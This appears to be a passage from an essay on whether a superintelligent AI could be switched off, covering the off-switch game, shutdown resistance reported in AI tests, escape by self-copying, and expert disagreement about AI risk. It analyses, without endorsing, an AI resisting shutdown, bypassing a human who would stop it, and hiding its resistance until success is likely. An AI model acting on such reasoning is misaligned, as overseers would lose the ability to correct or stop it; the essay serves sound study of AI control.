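Governments can stop models too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's "Washington made a frontier AI model disappear" calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises doubts about whether export law fits such a case.

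The government acted quickly and kept the models from customers for nearly three weeks, until 1 July. That is a real power, but the government exercised it by giving an order to a company with offices, lawyers and a great deal to lose. The order would not have worked on an agent running somewhere the company couldn't reach.

Switching off a model also wouldn't work if its weights, the numbers that make up its trained network, are public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people all over the world had already downloaded them, and nobody can delete every copy.

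Sometimes people can switch a model off but don't want to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and some described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. GPT-4o had not tried to stay available, but a superintelligent agent that wanted to keep running could deliberately make people reluctant to lose it.

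### The off-switch game

So far the agent has mostly left its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when an agent would have a reason to do this. In their game, a robot considering a plan can carry it out at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

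Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she always judges correctly, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore leaves its switch alone, because it can learn something it needs to know from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

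Real people make mistakes. If she misjudges the plan with probability e, whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is below zero once she is wrong in more than three cases in seven, or about 43%. Even then, this robot would not disable its switch. Acting is still worth −2, so it would turn itself off. A robot with more confidence in its plan behaves differently. If q is the probability it gives to the plan being good, waiting beats acting when

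20(1 − q)(1 − e) > 10qe

The left side is the harm she prevents by stopping bad plans, and the right side is the benefit she loses by stopping good ones.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
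| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without her |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without her |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without her |

A robot that is certain what a human wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, even if she never makes mistakes, and does worse by waiting if she sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes ignore the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

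The toddler is a worrying example, because a superintelligent agent might see adults the way adults see a toddler. It would probably become more confident about what people want as it learned more, while people would misjudge its plans more often as the plans became harder to follow. Both changes would give it less reason to wait for their decision.

The exact thresholds depend on how people make mistakes. I have used the same error rate for good and bad plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less often when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot has, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

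A more serious limitation is that the human in the game knows what the plan is worth. Suppose the robot has read a million medical records and knows that its plan is good, but the human has not read them and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Given what she knows, the plan is worth −2, so she would switch the robot off. The robot therefore gets 0 by waiting and 10 by acting. Unless it can show her what it knows, it has a reason to bypass her, even though its only goals are hers and she reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses cases like this and finds that a robot helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown.

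The robot might also have other ways of finding out what people want. It could then disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Arbital calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned everything it can about its objective has no further use for human correction, so if its designers described that objective wrongly, it will be confident in a mistaken conclusion.

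Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. A robot that has no idea what people want can't choose a plan worth proposing, and even milder excess doubt makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. Developers who sell agents to do complicated work without supervision will therefore be tempted to make them confident.

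All of this assumes an agent that wants what people want. The agent that only wants digits of pi learns nothing about pi when someone tries to switch it off, and it has an instrumental reason to stop them. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to change an agent's goal so that it would not mind being shut down, by crediting it after a shutdown with as much value as it would have expected from continuing. At best, this made the agent indifferent, so it would not resist shutdown but would not make an effort to keep the switch working either. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) showed that some learning methods can ignore interruptions, so that an agent that is still learning doesn't learn to avoid them.

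Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests; Futurism reported that OpenAI's o1 did so. LeCun could reply that their developers had trained them badly, and he might be right. But he would then be accepting that whether the switch works depends on what the agent wants and believes.

### The word "always"

Someone who has only switched off machines that could not resist will expect the next one to switch off too, whether or not it can resist. The intuition is therefore almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent agent could be switched off. But there is a good argument for part of it. Every AI, including the pi agent, runs on computers, which need electricity. If the agent runs on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection and a guard who pulls the plug at noon without reading its messages, it will stop at noon however intelligent it is.

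The intuition goes wrong over the word "always". It covers agents with copies in several countries, guards who have read the messages, and companies that would go bankrupt without their product. To stop an agent, people have to notice that something is wrong, agree to act, reach every copy and do all this before the harm is done. High reliability at each attempt is still a long way from "always". If each shutdown works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that a hundred in a row all work is

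0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Someone who fails to switch off a kettle, or OpenAI's research model, can try again. If a superintelligent agent copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switch after the first attempt failed, there might be no second attempt.

The failures might not be independent, either. An agent that wanted to keep running and understood its position would resist being switched off only when it expected to succeed, since a failed attempt would teach people to guard it better. We would expect ninety-nine smooth shutdowns in a laboratory from this agent, and also from one that had no objection to being off. The shutdowns are therefore good evidence that the equipment works, but very poor evidence about which kind of agent is being tested.

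The opposite intuition, that nobody could ever switch such an agent off, has the same weakness. A speaker quoted by Information Age said that an AI able to spread itself over the internet "has escaped in the instant that it is invented". But an agent that can reach a network has not necessarily copied itself across it. OpenAI's model made contact with the outside world in September, and a person stopped it within about three hours. A more capable agent would need less time, but it would still have to find computers powerful enough to run it and keep their owners from noticing.

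People can also do a good deal to keep the ability to stop an agent, by limiting where it runs and who can copy it, and by practising shutdowns while other people's work depends on it. Practising shutdowns may be the hardest of these. If a hospital can't treat its patients without the agent, its director may never dare to switch it off, even if the switch works perfectly.

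## What debunking does to disagreement between experts

Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). All three have known the main arguments for years, so some of their disagreement probably comes from differences in what seems plausible to them, and a debunking argument might remove that part.

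### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan challenged people who worry about one kind of disaster to explain why it frightens them so much more than the others. Yudkowsky, in *So Far*, answered with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied:

1. The orthogonality thesis is true, so AIs will not automatically be nice.
2. Instrumental convergence is true, and AIs would also hide their intentions from their programmers.
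3. AIs could become far more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.
4. Together, the first three make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and fully accepted the second statement. He rejected the third "at least in spirit", because he saw no reason to think such rapid progress plausible. He also rejected the fourth, writing that no species or group is automatically nice, so this was a "flimsy reason to worry". He expected some dangerous AIs, but only because governments would build them on purpose, and they scared him no more than bad governments already do.

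One of his readers objected that the second statement seems to make dangerous AIs easy to build by accident, with no bad government involved. This is a good objection, and Caplan's reply to Yudkowsky does not answer it. He seems to have accepted the argument about means and ends without finding it alarming.

The two men also compare AI with different things. Caplan compares it with governments, which people have lived with for a long time. Yudkowsky thinks that the good record of past technology is only a "surface generalization", which an understanding of causes can override. He points out that every year for centuries had a number lower than 2017, but nobody inferred that 2017 would not arrive. He is right about the calendar, but people understand calendars much better than they understand superintelligent agents. He admits that the causes will not, and should not, seem as clear to many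 other people as they do to him.

Caplan (2017), who still found the worry "fanciful", later made a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Caplan could have earned 3% above inflation elsewhere, the bet was worth taking as long as he put the chance of doom by 2030 below about 27%. Many people who are quite worried about AI could therefore have taken his side. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, which runs to 2056. So if Caplan wins, Yudkowsky will have little reason to change his mind.

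### What surveys show

Unlike Caplan, many experts do not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, recruited by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. The two groups agree to some extent, since 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

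Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those more familiar with it, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. That may be true of some people, but knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate the risks, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who were already worried may also have read more about the subject.

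Field also had the experts read a short passage. Some read a warning by Stuart Russell, for example, while others read a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Neither changed their views much, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the study.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave much more time to 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, which is about a 200-fold difference in odds. Neither group moved far towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that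 would bring their estimates closer together, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that a lack of information or of contact with other views can't explain the disagreement, because people were given so much of both that they would have changed their minds more. Intuition may be only part of the remaining explanation. The groups may also have forecast differently, for example in how much they relied on the record of past technologies, although forecasters still have to judge which past technologies are similar enough to count. The groups differed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of interviews on a popular podcast, traces disputes about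 existential risk mainly to different beliefs about causes. One side thinks people can design a complex system to behave as they intend, and the other expects behaviour that nobody designed.

### Insight that nobody can share

Some philosophers think a person can reasonably keep a belief that an equally able person rejects after hearing all the same arguments. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen describes his disagreement with David Lewis about whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. Van Inwagen thought they could not. Lewis, a formidable philosopher who understood every argument van Inwagen could offer, disagreed. Van Inwagen still believed he was right, and his best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he himself could not put into words.

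On this view, an intuition is private evidence. Caplan and Yudkowsky could share every argument and still have different evidence, so each might be entitled to stand firm. Van Inwagen gives everyday examples in a later chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). He can sometimes tell that his wife is angry when nobody else can, without knowing how, and mathematicians are often sure of a theorem before they can prove it. But husbands and mathematicians often find out later whether they were right, which is a reason to trust them next time, whereas nobody has had such feedback about superintelligent agents.

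Van Inwagen himself came to find the idea hard to believe. He disagrees with able philosophers about many things, so he would need a lucky quirk of the brain for each disagreement, and all these quirks would have to occur in one person.

Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, objects that the other side has intuitions too. Suppose two honest people with equally good eyesight look out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the lawn, and the other sees nobody. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement once they have told each other what they see, because neither has any reason to think the other's eyes are at fault. Similarly, someone who learns that a peer has the opposite intuition has learned of some evidence against her own view, and she can't dismiss it just because the intuition is someone else's.

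In the 2010 volume, Ralph Wedgwood defends standing firm in moral disagreements because he thinks it is rational to have a basic trust in one's own moral intuitions that one cannot have in anyone else's. This argument is less convincing for intuitions about AI, which are predictions. A person who wants to know what a machine will do has as much reason to consult another good forecaster's intuitions as her own.

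Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, uses two cases to show when people may ignore a disagreement. At a music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can largely ignore his opinion, because you know that parents overrate their children. In the other case, you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45, and the two of you have been right equally often in the past. You should now be much less sure of your answer. You can't dismiss hers because you calculated $43, since that calculation is what's in doubt.

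Christensen concludes that people should judge how reliable each side is without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A debunking argument can meet this condition, as the one about the father does. But if Yudkowsky dismissed Caplan's intuition on the grounds that governments are obviously the wrong comparison, he would be relying on part of what they disagree about. Caplan's record on past bets, which he says impressed Yudkowsky, is better evidence of his reliability because it does not depend on who is right about AI. It is still limited evidence, since someone who bets well on familiar subjects may not judge an unfamiliar one well.

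Philosophers disagree about conciliation, the view that people should often become less confident when their equals disagree with them. Adam Elga points out that people who accept conciliation will meet equals who reject it, and would then have to become less confident in conciliation itself. To avoid this problem, he exempts disagreements about disagreement. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) defends the view but notes that someone has already written its obituary. A person who rejects the general view can still accept that an opponent's intuition is worth something if her own is.

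### Two experts with opposite intuitions

Suppose the arguments that two experts share would lead each to put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One also has an intuition of danger that multiplies the odds by 5, so hers become 5 to 4, or 56%. The other has an intuition of safety that divides the odds by 5, so his become 1 to 20, or 5%.

| What happens to the intuitions | Worried expert | Sceptical expert |
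|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own | 56% | 5% |
| Someone debunks only hers | 20% | 5% |
| Someone debunks only his | 56% | 20% |
| Both lose half their weight | 36% | 10% |
| Someone debunks both | 20% | 20% |

In the fourth row, each intuition keeps half its weight on a logarithmic scale, so it changes the odds by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

A journalist who averaged the two experts' estimates before any debunking would report 30%. She would report 12% if someone had first debunked only the worried expert's intuition, and 38% if someone had debunked only the sceptic's. People who debunk only their opponents can therefore substantially change the estimate the public hears without producing any new evidence about AI.

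The experts could also reach 20% by conciliating. If each gave both intuitions full weight, they would multiply the odds by 5, then divide by 5, and return to their starting odds. This result matches the last row only because the intuitions are equally strong. If the sceptic's intuition only halved the odds, conciliating would take both experts to 38%, while debunking both intuitions would still take them to 20%.

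Real experts can rarely separate their intuitions from the arguments so neatly. Caplan's scepticism, for example, affects how plausible he finds the third statement of the argument. If he and Yudkowsky both set aside what merely seems plausible to them, they may have no figure left that they both accept. They would then need evidence about how fast AI can improve.

### Why the other side's intuition looks like the biased one

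In "The Bias Blind Spot" (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked students to compare themselves with other students on various qualities. Most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to do this and asked whether it had affected their answers. Only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves highly thought they had been too generous. Most thought their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

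Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where they usually find none, but judge other people by how they behave. An expert who is worried about AI remembers her years of careful thinking, but sees a sceptic as someone who expects AI to be harmless because the software he has worked with was. The sceptic also remembers thinking carefully, and sees her as someone who has read a lot of science fiction. Intelligence does not seem to protect people from this. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

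People also tend to look for a debunking explanation after they have decided that someone is wrong. *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen 2018) distinguishes explaining why you can disregard a friend's belief from explaining how she came to be mistaken. If Pinker has other reasons to think a takeover unlikely, projection may explain why people fear one, but that explanation, like Hanson's "othering", adds little to those reasons.

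### Choosing the test first

A fair procedure would require both sides to state their test for reliable intuitions before they know whom it counts against. They might agree, for example, to give little weight to the intuitions of anyone who gains from being believed. This rule would count against people who own shares in AI companies, and also against researchers whose salaries depend on others being worried about AI. If someone would drop the rule on learning that it applied to her own side, she was not using it to test reliability.

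An organiser could also describe how each expert came to have an intuition, without revealing what it was, and ask judges from both camps how much weight it deserved. One description might say that the expert had built software for thirty years and expects future systems to behave like the ones she knows. The judges could often guess which side she was on, so it would be better to agree first on rules for weighing intuitions, using other subjects. They could check which kinds of intuition turned out to be right in old forecasts about aircraft, nuclear power or the internet.

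If a fair test shows that only one expert's intuition is unreliable, as with Aksel's father, only that expert has to revise their view. But people need a track record to check such findings against, because feeling sure that they have spotted someone else's mistake is not enough. Christensen imagines a mathematics test with tempting wrong answers. If you think you have spotted a trap and your friend picks the answer you rejected, you are probably right. But suppose the test also includes right answers that look like traps, and your friend has been right as often as you in past disagreements of this kind. Then you should no longer be confident, even though the answer looks just as much like a trap as before.

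Experts on AI are starting to have such a record. In 2016 Caplan wrote that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities well before the ten years were up. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if, before the world ended, an AI could pass for human in a one-hour test of every ability a conversation can reveal. Today's models can do much of what such a test would cover, which counts somewhat against him, though a determined examiner might still be able to tell they aren't human. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, underestimated how fast AI would improve, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The skilled forecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI later achieved. That is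 a good reason to trust their forecasts of AI progress less, but it is a much weaker test of anyone's intuition about what a superintelligent agent would want.
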